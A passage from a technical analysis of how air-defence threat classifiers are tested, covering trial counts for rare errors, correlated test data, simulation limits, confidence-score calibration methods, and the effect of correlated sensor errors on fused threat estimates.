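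Some published figures do not measure detection. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of birds and drones in colour and infrared images, estimates how far the two classes overlap and uses the overlap to calculate an upper bound on classification error. The paper cautions that this bound is not a detector's error rate, because the calculation starts from small patches that annotators have already located and labelled.

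A useful test report gives two miss rates: the share of threats that never became a track, and the share of tracked threats that the software mislabelled. To measure the first, testers need a record of every threat's position from a source other than the radar under test.

### How many trials a rare error requires

Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which an error-free test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

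(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show an error rate below 1 in 20,000, close to Patriot's two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, testers need about 60,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the condition becomes e^(−*np*)(1 + *np*) = 0.05, which gives *np* ≈ 4.74, so they need about 95,000 trials.

| Rate to be shown | Trials with no error | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
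|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 460 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| Below 1 in 4,600 | 14,000 | 22,000 | 29,000 |
| Below 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 95,000 | 126,000 |
| Below 1 in 46,000 | 138,000 | 218,000 | 290,000 |

Testers have to fix the number of trials and the number of errors allowed before they start. Suppose they plan 60,000 trials with no errors allowed, but after one error they extend the test to 95,000 and pass the classifier if there isn't a second. A classifier whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 20,000 then has about an 8 per cent chance of passing, up from 5 per cent.

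These numbers are for false alarms, where each trial needs only a harmless object. To measure misses, testers need threats or convincing substitutes, and live tests provide very few. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers into one network. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025), a company release, reports that IBCS succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. If the tests were independent and alike, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9 per cent.

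A flight test can also succeed without showing that a series of decisions was correct. In one IBCS test, a Patriot missile misfired and another interceptor destroyed the target, according to Defense Daily's *Patriot MSE Missile Misfired During Most Recent IBCS Flight Test*. The test was a success if counted by target, but one failure and one success if counted by missile. Neither count gives the classifier's error rate, because the crew and the software had prior information that a target was coming.

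### Why related trials count for less

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the trials are independent. Tracks from the same test day share the weather, the radar's calibration and often the same few aircraft, so if the software handles one correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too.

When tracks from the same day are correlated, a test provides less information than the same number of independent tracks would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tracks per day and ρ is the correlation between tracks on the same day. With 100 tracks a day and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. A test of 60,000 tracks over 600 days then counts as about 5,500 independent tracks. If the classifier makes no errors, the test shows that its error rate is below roughly 1 in 1,800, whereas 60,000 independent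 tracks would show that it is below roughly 1 in 20,000.

Adding more tracks on each day hardly helps, because at that correlation a day can never count for more than ten independent tracks, however many aircraft are flying. The testers would need at least 6,000 such days to match 60,000 independent tracks. Testing at several sites, in different seasons and with different radars helps more, because it tests the classifier under new conditions that may reveal errors. The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a test that produces no errors cannot show whether errors would have clustered.

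Counting radar returns exaggerates the evidence even more. The dataset in *Segmentation of Drone Collision Hazards in Airborne RADAR Point Clouds Using PointNet* (2023) has almost 1.2 million returns from about two hours of flight, with up to a thousand a second recorded near the ground. A tester who treated each return as an independent trial and found no errors could claim an error rate below 1 in 400,000, even though the data covered only those two hours and a limited number of objects.

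Correlation between training and test data causes a related problem called leakage. If recordings from one session end up in both sets, a learned model can score well by recognising that session's background noise. *EchoHawk* includes a cautionary study of this kind of leakage. Assigning each whole session or day to either the training set or the test set prevents it.

### Live trials, recorded data and simulation

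A live trial uses the real radar, software and crew together, so it can expose faults that nobody thought to model. DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. ExecutiveGov's *Army Demonstrates Integrated Battle Command System* reported that soldiers shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles with their first shots in an Army test of IBCS on 2 October 2025. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent.

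Harmless traffic is much easier to find than threats. A radar near an airport can collect thousands of non-threat tracks, but most will come from airliners on published routes with working transponders. These tracks provide little evidence about how a classifier would treat a friendly fighter with a dead transponder descending towards a battery. Testers have to stage that case and report it separately.

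Recorded data let testers run each new version of the software on the same sensor input, with real weather and clutter. But if the new software would have directed the radar to take another measurement, the recording won't contain it. Testers may also be unable to get the best recordings. Patriot has been used in combat in Ukraine, yet DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its entry on US missile defence testing in fiscal year 2025, states that the office has no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the US system, did analyse how its equipment performed in real attacks that year, and DOT&E called the analysis "highly valuable".

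Simulation can provide many more trials than live testing can, including situations too dangerous or expensive to fly. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says a simulator for the F-35 fighter produced realistic scenarios with more threats than testers could have staged in the open air. A simulator could test a threat classifier thousands of times on a missile attack that includes a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder.

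Every simulated threat is based on someone's model, so error rates measured in simulation can differ from those in real use. If simulated missiles and aircraft are easier to tell apart by speed and altitude than real ones, both error rates will come out too low. A simulator that is harsher than real conditions can make them too high. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the classifier performs in the simulator, but they do not make the simulator more realistic. A learned model trained on the same simulator may also have picked up patterns that exist only there, which would lower its measured error rates further.

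The bias is a current concern in missile defence. DOT&E has reported since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than the agency develops targets and threat models. Patriot still has no accredited model, meaning one that an independent body has judged good enough for its intended use. Flight tests could help correct the models, but DOT&E finds that the agency often designs the tests to demonstrate a new capability and gives less weight to operational realism.

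The three methods are most useful in combination. Testers can simulate events they have flown or recorded and compare the results. If the simulator predicts the errors that occurred, they have some reason to trust it in similar conditions, but much less for a new missile or a much larger attack.

### What published classifiers report

The accuracy of a classifier is the share of all its labels that are correct. If π is the share of threats in the test set, then:

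accuracy = π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π)(1 − false alarm rate)

Many combinations of false alarm rate and miss rate can produce the same accuracy figure. At 93.8 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of threats and non-threats, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 12.4 per cent. If only a tenth of the objects are threats, the false alarm rate could be no higher than 6.9 per cent, but the miss rate could be as high as 62 per cent. Software that labelled every object in the Iraq example harmless would be 99.98 per cent accurate but would miss all nine missiles.

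The 93.8 per cent figure comes from Volkov, Brechka and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response*. The team at Ukraine's air force university in Kharkiv tested several learned models. A neural network for images was 92.8 per cent accurate. Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were 90.4 and 93.8 per cent accurate respectively at the final stage of threat classification.

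The training data were synthetic examples and two open image collections. The larger collection has more than 280,000 objects in 15 classes, photographed from the air, whereas a ground-based air defence camera records its targets from below or the side. Volkov and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. They do not report whether similar images could fall into different parts. They also do not report the number of threats and non-threats or include a table of which classes the models confused, so readers cannot work out the two error rates from the accuracies.

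The article reports a false alarm rate of 5.6 per cent but does not define the denominator. If the denominator is the number of harmless objects, the same rate would produce about 2,300 false alarms over the 41,000 flights in the Iraq example. It also reports F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.91. F1 combines missed threats and false alarms in one number, so it does not show the rate of each.

The image network was up to 94.3 per cent accurate in standard conditions but 86.7 per cent accurate in fog or rain, more than doubling the error rate. Retraining brought the average back to 91.5 per cent. In simulations of 18 protected sites, the system prevented the attack in 15. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations did not quantify how often the system misidentified civilian aircraft. The study supports further development of such models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one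 could safely fire without human review.

Taşdemir and Atan (2026) had little data for *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*. They collected 223 targets from the results tables of 56 earlier studies and described each by 26 criteria, such as speed, altitude and IFF status. That requires 5,798 values, but the studies supplied only 1,552, so the researchers estimated the other 4,246 (73 per cent), partly from targets with similar threat scores. They used 70 per cent of the targets for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent (about 45 targets) for testing.

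The network's scores on those targets had a correlation of 0.96 with the expected scores. But the expected scores were partly a weighted sum of the same 26 criteria the network received as input, so the high correlation mainly shows that the network learned the formula. None of the targets had a label recording whether it turned out to be hostile, so the false alarm and miss rates cannot be calculated. The formula also raises the threat score when information is missing, so that the system does not overlook poorly observed targets. That could reduce misses, but it could also make a friendly aircraft that fails to reply look more dangerous.

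A correct type label does not establish whether an object is hostile. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports an initial accuracy of 93 per cent for its baseline, a learned decision tree. Programmed rules then combine the target's type with its behaviour to decide whether it is hostile. An error in judging the behaviour could therefore cause a false alarm even if the type was right.

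*EchoHawk* is more informative because it reports the share of drones detected at fixed false alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, which shows both false alarms and misses at a known threshold. Even the 1 per cent rate is 200 times as high as a limit of 1 in 20,000.

### Operational tests in 2025 and 2026

In operational tests, soldiers use a system under conditions meant to resemble combat. DOT&E's recent public reports describe several such tests of air defence equipment, but the entries on the two radars below and on missile defence as a whole give no false alarm rate or miss rate for a threat classifier. They also do not specify whether the software uses programmed rules or learned models.

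The Army tested three prototypes of the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, a new radar for Patriot, from July to December 2024. According to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, the test gave some insight into the radar's effectiveness against aircraft and other air-breathing threats, but the results are in a classified report of April 2025. DOT&E made no finding on ballistic missiles because it judged the accreditation of the simulation invalid for the test. On mechanical matters, the public entry reports that the radar had low reliability and took too long to set up and move.

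Sentinel A4, another Army radar, is supposed to detect, classify and track drones, cruise missiles and aircraft. The Army ran the first phase of its main operational test from February to April 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the test radars did not represent the production version, and that the test lacked a realistic network and the weapons that would use the radar's data. The Army scheduled a second phase for early 2026, with one production radar and two prototypes. It also planned to use simulated air battles, but DOT&E said the simulation tools still needed validation and accreditation.

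The Army began another operational test of IBCS in June 2025 and expected to finish it in early 2026. DOT&E planned to include its assessment only in a classified report. In its brief public account of Patriot in combat, DOT&E said the system showed "some capability" against a raid when Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in 2025.

Secrecy is justified because an opponent could exploit a published list of the objects that a classifier tends to miss. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the classified reports contain enough independent trials to support a low error rate. This makes DOT&E's independent review more important, but the office's capacity is in question. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned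 in June 2026 that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the test office.

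## Checking that the confidence score can be trusted

The firing rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*) is valid only if a score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance that the object is hostile. Error rates can't confirm this, because they only measure how often the classifier is wrong at one threshold. If one classifier gives a typical target a score of 0.91 and another gives it 0.999, at least one of them has the probability wrong, yet both can raise the same false alarms and miss the same threats at a threshold of 0.9.

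The problem arises mainly with learned models, because programmed rules usually produce a label without a probability. Testers can still check how often a rule's label is correct, as with Patriot's engagements in Iraq.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Let *S* be the score that a classifier gives a track. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value *s* that it reports,

P(the object is hostile | *S* = *s*) = *s*.

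*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the definition for any number of classes. The definition applies to groups of tracks, because a single object is either hostile or not.

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. Testers run the classifier on tracks whose true identity they know and sort the tracks into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, they plot the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of hostile tracks on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because fewer tracks were hostile than the scores implied. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises using the mean score rather than the bin's midpoint, because the midpoint can mislead when scores cluster near one end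 of the bin. His example also includes error bars, which matter most in bins with few tracks.

A decision to fire depends on the probability of the hostile class, so that is the probability to check. Many publications instead measure confidence in the highest-scoring class, which Lane calls the most common form of calibration. Under this measure, a track with a hostile score of 0.02 counts as a harmless object with a confidence of 0.98. The stricter class-wise form checks the probability of each class separately, so overestimates for one class cannot cancel underestimates for another.

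### A small average error and a large one at the top

The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and outcomes, weighted by the number of tracks in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*h*ᵦ − *s*ᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of tracks, *n*ᵦ the number in bin *b*, *h*ᵦ the share of them that are hostile and *s*ᵦ their mean score. In an invented test of 1,000 tracks, the classifier reports only three different scores:

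| Score | Tracks | Hostile tracks | Share hostile | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 2 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 44 | 55 per cent | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 14 | 70 per cent | 0.29 | 0.006 |

The ECE is only about 0.01, but a battery with a firing threshold of 0.9 would shoot at the 20 tracks in the last row, six of which (30 per cent) are not hostile. Those six false engagements are 30 times the 0.2 that a commander would have expected from the scores.

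The error also changes when firing is justified. If the true probability were 0.99, firing would be justified as long as a false engagement was less than 99 times as bad as a miss. At the actual probability of 0.70, that limit falls to about 2.3 times.

The ECE is low because 900 of the 1,000 tracks are easy ones that nobody would fire at. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), a paper on classifying astronomical images, warns that averaging hides local errors in this way and also reports the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. For these tracks it is 0.29. Similarly, one method compared in *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which maps land cover from radar and optical satellite images, had an ECE of only 0.012 on cloudy scenes, although its accuracy fell noticeably below its confidence.

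Measuring confidence in the highest-scoring class would make the problem in the invented test even harder to see. The 900 tracks with a hostile score of 0.02 would have a confidence of 0.98, and with ten equal bins they would share a bin with the 20 tracks at 0.99. The gap in that bin would be about 0.006, so the maximum calibration error would fall from 0.29 to 0.05, and the six false engagements would no longer be visible in the diagram.

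Testers therefore need to check calibration near the firing threshold, using only the tracks that the system might fire at, and report the number of those tracks. With 14 hostile tracks out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from 46 to 88 per cent. Even if all 20 had been hostile, the true share could be as low as 86 per cent. To show that the true share is at least 99 per cent, testers need about 300 independent high-scoring tracks, all of them hostile. If 2 per cent of tracks score that high, as they do here, the whole test needs about 15,000 tracks. A classifier whose true share is exactly 99 per cent would nearly always fail such a test, so testers should agree beforehand on a slightly lower share to accept.

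Opposite errors can also cancel within a single bin. Lane describes a diagram that splits each bin into two groups, chosen so that their accuracy differs as much as possible. For a threat classifier, an obvious split is by type of threat. Scores of 0.9 might be too low for ballistic missiles and too high for anti-radiation missiles, yet correct on average across the two.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hostile object and 0 for any other. Lower is better. The invented test has a Brier score of 0.0435. Replacing the three confidence scores with the true shares (0.02, 0.55 and 0.70) would lower it only to 0.0416, because the Brier score also depends on how well the classifier separates threats from non-threats. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used the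 Brier score to check that its conclusions did not depend on the choice of ECE. The Brier score is useful for comparing two models on the same tracks, but because it averages over all tracks, it can hide an error near the threshold, as ECE can.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Suppose a classifier gives every threat a score of 0.51 and every non-threat 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 separates them without error, but the scores are badly calibrated because all the tracks at 0.51 are hostile and none of those at 0.49 are. Another classifier gives every track in the 1,000-track test a score of 0.076, the overall share of threats. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the score is the same for threats and non-threats.

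The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen non-threat, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The classifier with three scores has an AUROC of 0.86. Correcting its scores to 0.02, 0.55 and 0.70 does not change the AUROC because their order stays the same.

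A force could choose its threshold from measured error rates, which depend only on the ranking, without calibrating the scores. This works if the threshold stays fixed and conditions resemble those of the test. It stops working when the commander changes the relative weight given to missed threats and false alarms, when the base rate changes, or when an operator reads the number on the screen as a probability. Lane adds that calibration matters when software combines the outputs of several systems. An overconfident classifier would then have too much influence on the result.

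### Correcting a score for a new base rate

In the Iraq example, a score calibrated on a half-hostile test set was far too high for the field, but developers can correct such a score for the new base rate. Let π be the share of threats in the test set. Before any sensor evidence, the odds that an object is hostile are π/(1 − π). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more often a threat produces a given score than a non-threat does:

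*s* / (1 − *s*) = *L* × π / (1 − π)

On a test set that is half hostile, the prior odds are 1, so a score of 0.99 implies a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99. If there is one threat for every 4,000 non-threats, the same evidence gives odds of 99/4,000, or a probability of about 2.4 per cent that the object is a threat.

If π′ is the base rate in the field and *s*′ the corrected score, dividing out the old odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

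*s*′ / (1 − *s*′) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

The corrected score then goes into the firing rule. When there is one threat per 4,000 non-threats, a track needs a likelihood ratio of 36,000 to reach a corrected probability of 0.9. That corresponds to a score of 0.99997 on a test set in which half the tracks are hostile. A screen with two decimal places would show both this score and a score of 0.996 as 1.00, although 0.996 corrects to a probability of only about 0.06.

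Few tests could support a claim that precise. Even if every threat scored above a threshold, a ratio of 36,000 for the tracks above it would mean that fewer than 1 in 36,000 non-threats scored that high. Showing this requires about 108,000 independent non-threat tracks, with none scoring above the threshold.

The force also has to estimate π′ from intelligence or recent traffic. If it assumes one threat per 4,000 non-threats when the true figure is one per 400, it will correct a score of 0.99 to 2.4 per cent when the right answer is about 20 per cent.

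The correction assumes that only the proportion of threats differs between the test and the field. Threats must look the same in both, and so must non-threats. The assumption fails if the non-threats in the test were airliners with working transponders but those in the field include fighters with broken ones. For fighters like these, a score of 0.99 might be only five times as common among threats as among non-threats. The probability would then be about 0.1 per cent, not 2.4, and changing π′ would not reveal the error.

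### Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and ensembles

Developers can also correct scores without retraining the classifier. They need a calibration set of labelled tracks that is separate from the training and final test data.

Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single number, the temperature *T*. It is arguably the most common calibration method, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). With two classes, the software converts each score *s* to its log-odds, *z* = ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], divides *z* by *T*, and converts the result back into a score. Developers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the known outcomes in the calibration set. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence.

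Temperature scaling can't repair a classifier that is well calibrated at low scores and overconfident at high ones. In the invented test, setting *T* = 2 lowers the middle group's score from 0.60 to 0.55, which is exactly right, but lowers the top group's score only from 0.99 to 0.91, which is still far too high. It also raises the score of the 900 low-scoring tracks from 0.02 to 0.125, so the ECE rises from 0.01 to about 0.10. The *T* that best fits all 1,000 outcomes is about 1.1, because the low-scoring tracks dominate the fit, and it lowers the top score only to about 0.985.

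Isotonic regression is more flexible. The software sorts the calibration tracks by score and finds the share of hostile tracks at each level. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower share than the group below it, the software merges the two and gives them their combined share. The result is a step function that never falls as the score rises, and the software replaces each new score with the value of its step. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates human poses from radar, uses the same technique to correct its uncertainty estimates.

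In the invented test, isotonic regression would change scores of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.99 to 0.02, 0.55 and 0.70, which exactly match the share of hostile tracks at each score. But the 0.70 is based on only 20 tracks, so the interval of 46 to 88 per cent still applies. If all 20 had happened to be hostile, the software would have given a score of 1.00, meaning certainty.

Neither method can move a threat above a non-threat that originally scored higher, though isotonic regression can give them the same score. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of software that extracts information from documents, checked 400 results after temperature scaling and found the ranking measures exactly unchanged in 399. It also notes that anyone with labelled examples from the new setting could get the same decisions by moving the decision threshold. For an interception system, recalibration makes it possible to set the threshold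 by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss, but it does not reduce both kinds of error at the same time.

Developers can also build an ensemble by training several networks with different random starting values and averaging their probabilities. If three networks give a track 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the ensemble reports 0.78, and the disagreement is a sign that the track is unusual. *Classification of Radio Sources Through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) built an ensemble for astronomy by fine-tuning a pre-trained network 50 times, each time with new random starting values in the final stage that assigns the class.

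Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If that data included no friendly fighters with dead transponders, the networks may all classify one as hostile with high confidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for two-class problems, notes earlier findings that ensembles can report arbitrarily low uncertainty for unfamiliar data. Running several networks also takes more computing time, which is scarce when a system must decide within seconds.

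### Early findings on overconfidence

Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017), which reported that networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. Of the remedies it tested, temperature scaling was the simplest and often the most effective. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections, which are applied after training, perform poorly under distribution shift.

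The 2017 result does not hold for every later design. Lane cites research by Minderer and colleagues in which newer networks were among the best calibrated, and the type of network affected calibration more than its size did. But *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still reports overconfidence in two image classifiers and a language model. In each, calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep a more overconfident one, though nobody has shown that radar classifiers follow the same pattern.

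### Why a shift can break calibration

A classifier can stay calibrated when conditions change. Dong and colleagues examined covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance that an object with given features is hostile stays the same. They proved that calibration carries over exactly when, for each score, the objects given that score have the same average true chance of being hostile in the old and new conditions.

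For example, suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to two kinds of track, one hostile 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. If the test contains equal numbers of each, 80 per cent are hostile and the score is correct. If nine out of ten such tracks in the field are of the second kind, only 72 per cent are hostile, so the score is too high even though the classifier and the hostile rate for each kind have not changed.

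Distance can cause such a change in mixture. *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), a study of car radar, explains that a weaker return contains less information about an object's class. Yet training labels assign the same certainty to a faint, distant object as to a close one. A classifier might be calibrated on average over all distances but overconfident at long range, where an interception system would ideally make its decision. Testers can check this by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each range band.

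### Experiments with radar

The closest public test to air defence comes from *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used 71 recordings from a shore-based radar at Yantai in China. The recordings lasted about 65 seconds each and were taken an hour apart over three days in November 2022, in sea states 2 to 5 (smooth to rough). They contained cargo ships, two steel buoys and one simulated target that the researchers added. The researchers trained eight versions of a neural network, each on a single recording, and tested each version on the other 70, which gave 560 results.

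If a detector is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate its error rate without knowing what any object really was. Zang and colleagues measured how far this estimate was from the true error rate. They grouped the results by true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so that the many easy recordings did not dominate the average. The estimate was off by an average of 32.2 percentage points when the detector only had to separate targets from sea clutter, and by 38.3 points with five classes. Expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so with the same weighting it must have been at least as large as these figures.

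The estimates were mostly too optimistic, and the gap was widest where the detector made the most errors. A crew watching the average confidence would have had little warning that the software was failing. Because of the equal weighting, the error on a typical recording was probably smaller than 32.2 points. Detecting a ship in rough water is also a different task from deciding whether an aircraft is hostile. But the data are real radar returns, and the change in conditions was an ordinary change in the state of the sea.

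Ensembles have shown some promise with car radar. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) used one to estimate the angles of two neighbouring objects. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed between about 4 and 10 degrees in familiar conditions. It rose to as much as 80 degrees when the signal was weaker than any in training, which is the warning a user would want. But the large increase appeared only in roughly the riskier half of the predictions, and the experiment tested angle estimates, not class scores.

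### Experiments with driving data and ordinary images

The best comparison of recalibration methods comes from driving research. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects on nuScenes, a public dataset of street scenes. They fitted each method on normal data, then tested it on data corrupted in ten ways at three levels of severity. The table shows the calibration error of the detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

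| Method | Normal data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.5 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| Temperature scaling, one *T* for all classes | 10.1 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| Temperature scaling, one *T* per class | 7.8 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| Isotonic regression, one staircase per class | 1.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| Ensemble of six networks | 16.0 per cent | Not reported |

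Isotonic regression left by far the smallest error on normal data. Its error almost quadrupled under corruption, but was still much smaller than with no correction. According to the paper, the corrected scores came close to the uncorrected ones under corruption. This is roughly true of the camera detector with a single correction for all classes (12.0 to 12.3 per cent, against 13.0), but not of the best lidar results.

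Using a separate isotonic correction for each class left an error of 1.9 per cent on normal data, compared with 9.9 per cent for a single correction across all classes. A threat classifier might also benefit from separate corrections for drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, if testers could find enough labelled tracks of each.

The ensemble did slightly worse than no correction and also found objects less accurately. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the six networks' detections, which often combined neighbouring objects into one. An interception system tracking a tight formation of drones could have the same problem. The calibration measure covers only the objects the detector reported, not those it missed.

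The researchers also measured how much each detection resembled the training data and used that to adjust the correction. On corrupted lidar data, this reduced the error of the best isotonic version only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

Experiments with ordinary, medical and satellite images show that a correction can also make confidence scores less reliable. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ECE before and after temperature scaling. For networks with standard training, ECE fell from 12.2 to 6.2 per cent on tissue samples from unfamiliar hospitals and from 41.9 to 5.7 per cent on satellite images of different regions, but rose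 from 25.8 to 36.2 per cent on artificially corrupted photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also changed the training, filtering fine detail out of some images so that the network relied less on texture. This reduced ECE on the tissue samples to 2.4 per cent without temperature scaling.

Nobody can tell from the familiar data alone whether a correction will help or harm in new conditions. A few labelled examples from those conditions help but may not be enough. In *VERDICT*, fitting the temperature on 100 examples from each new setting reduced ECE in all eight, by 0.004 to 0.159. ECE was still 0.069 to 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 in familiar settings.

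### Monitoring a classifier without labels

In combat, a crew rarely learns the true identity of every object in time to recalibrate the detector. Zang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a detector's error rate without such labels. Their method compares the probabilities that the detector reports with the class proportions in its training data. If 5 per cent of the training examples were targets and the detector now reports targets in 30 per cent of cases, the method treats the difference as evidence of error. A refined version was off by 2.2 percentage points with two classes and 6.2 with five, far better than estimates based on average confidence.

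The method depends on the class proportions staying roughly the same. That was reasonable for a radar watching the same stretch of water, but in air defence the share of threats jumps when an attack begins. If it rose from 1 to 30 per cent and the classifier labelled every object correctly with full confidence, the basic version of the method would give an estimated error rate of 29 per cent. The method can also miss errors that leave the totals unchanged, as Zang and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that mistook ten aircraft for missiles and ten missiles for aircraft would still count the right number of each.

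## Testing whether the sensors are independent

Designers often add a second sensor when they cannot fully trust the score from one. If radar and an infrared camera both indicate a missile, a commander has more reason to believe it than if only radar does. The strength of that extra evidence depends on whether the two sensors tend to be wrong about the same objects. If each raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 harmless aircraft, both will be wrong on 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but on 1 in 200 if half of each sensor's false alarms are on the same aircraft as the other's. The arithmetic is the same whether programmed rules, a learned model or a person combines the evidence.

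### Combining evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios

Besides radar and IFF, a system may have an infrared camera, which records an object's heat, and a data link, such as the Link 16 radio network that US ships and fighters use. Friendly units report their positions and share their radar tracks over the link.

Sensor fusion combines this evidence into one estimate. A common method is to apply Bayes' rule repeatedly, multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ:

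odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

In an invented example, the radar software and the camera software each raise an alarm on 95 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of non-threats, so an alarm from either has a likelihood ratio of 95. With nine threats and 41,000 harmless flights, as in Iraq, one alarm means a 2 per cent chance that the object is hostile. Alarms from both have a combined ratio of 95 × 95 = 9,025, which raises the chance to 66 per cent.

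This multiplication is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent given the true class. The exact second factor is

*L*₂ = P(*e*₂ | *e*₁, threat) / P(*e*₂ | *e*₁, non-threat),

which takes the first sensor's evidence into account. The software can leave *e*₁ out if the harmless objects that fool the radar are no more likely than other harmless objects to fool the camera, and if the same holds for threats. The sensors' outputs can still agree most of the time, because two good sensors are usually both right.

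Real objects can easily break this condition. A friendly jet descending fast towards a battery may look like a missile on radar. It may also look like one on camera, because its wings are hard to make out head-on.

Developers can avoid assuming that the sensors are independent by training a single model on data from all of them, so that it learns how often they err together. But the model can learn this only if the training data include such joint errors. If every recording comes from a day when the equipment worked, the model cannot learn how to interpret a missing transponder reply when the ship's own IFF set has failed.

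### How correlation weakens a second sensor

Let both sensors have a false alarm rate of *a*. For any harmless object, let *X* be 1 if the radar raises a false alarm and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the same for the camera. Each variable has a mean of *a* and a variance of *a*(1 − *a*), so the correlation between their errors is

*r* = [P(both wrong) − *a*²] / [*a*(1 − *a*)].

Rearranging gives the rate at which both sensors are wrong together:

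P(both wrong) = *a*² + *r* · *a*(1 − *a*)

The table applies the formula to the invented sensors, with *a* = 0.01, and to the traffic over Iraq, under the assumption that the sensors' misses are independent.

| Error correlation *r* | Rate at which both are wrong | Joint false alarms in 41,000 flights | Chance that a joint alarm is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 4 | 66 per cent |
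| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 45 | 15 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 207 | 4 per cent |

Software that assumes independence would report 66 per cent in all three cases. If a false engagement were as bad as a miss, the firing rule would then justify a shot at every joint alarm. At a correlation of 0.5, the battery would then fire at about 207 friendly aircraft to engage eight missiles. The fused score would be far too high even if each sensor's score were perfectly calibrated.

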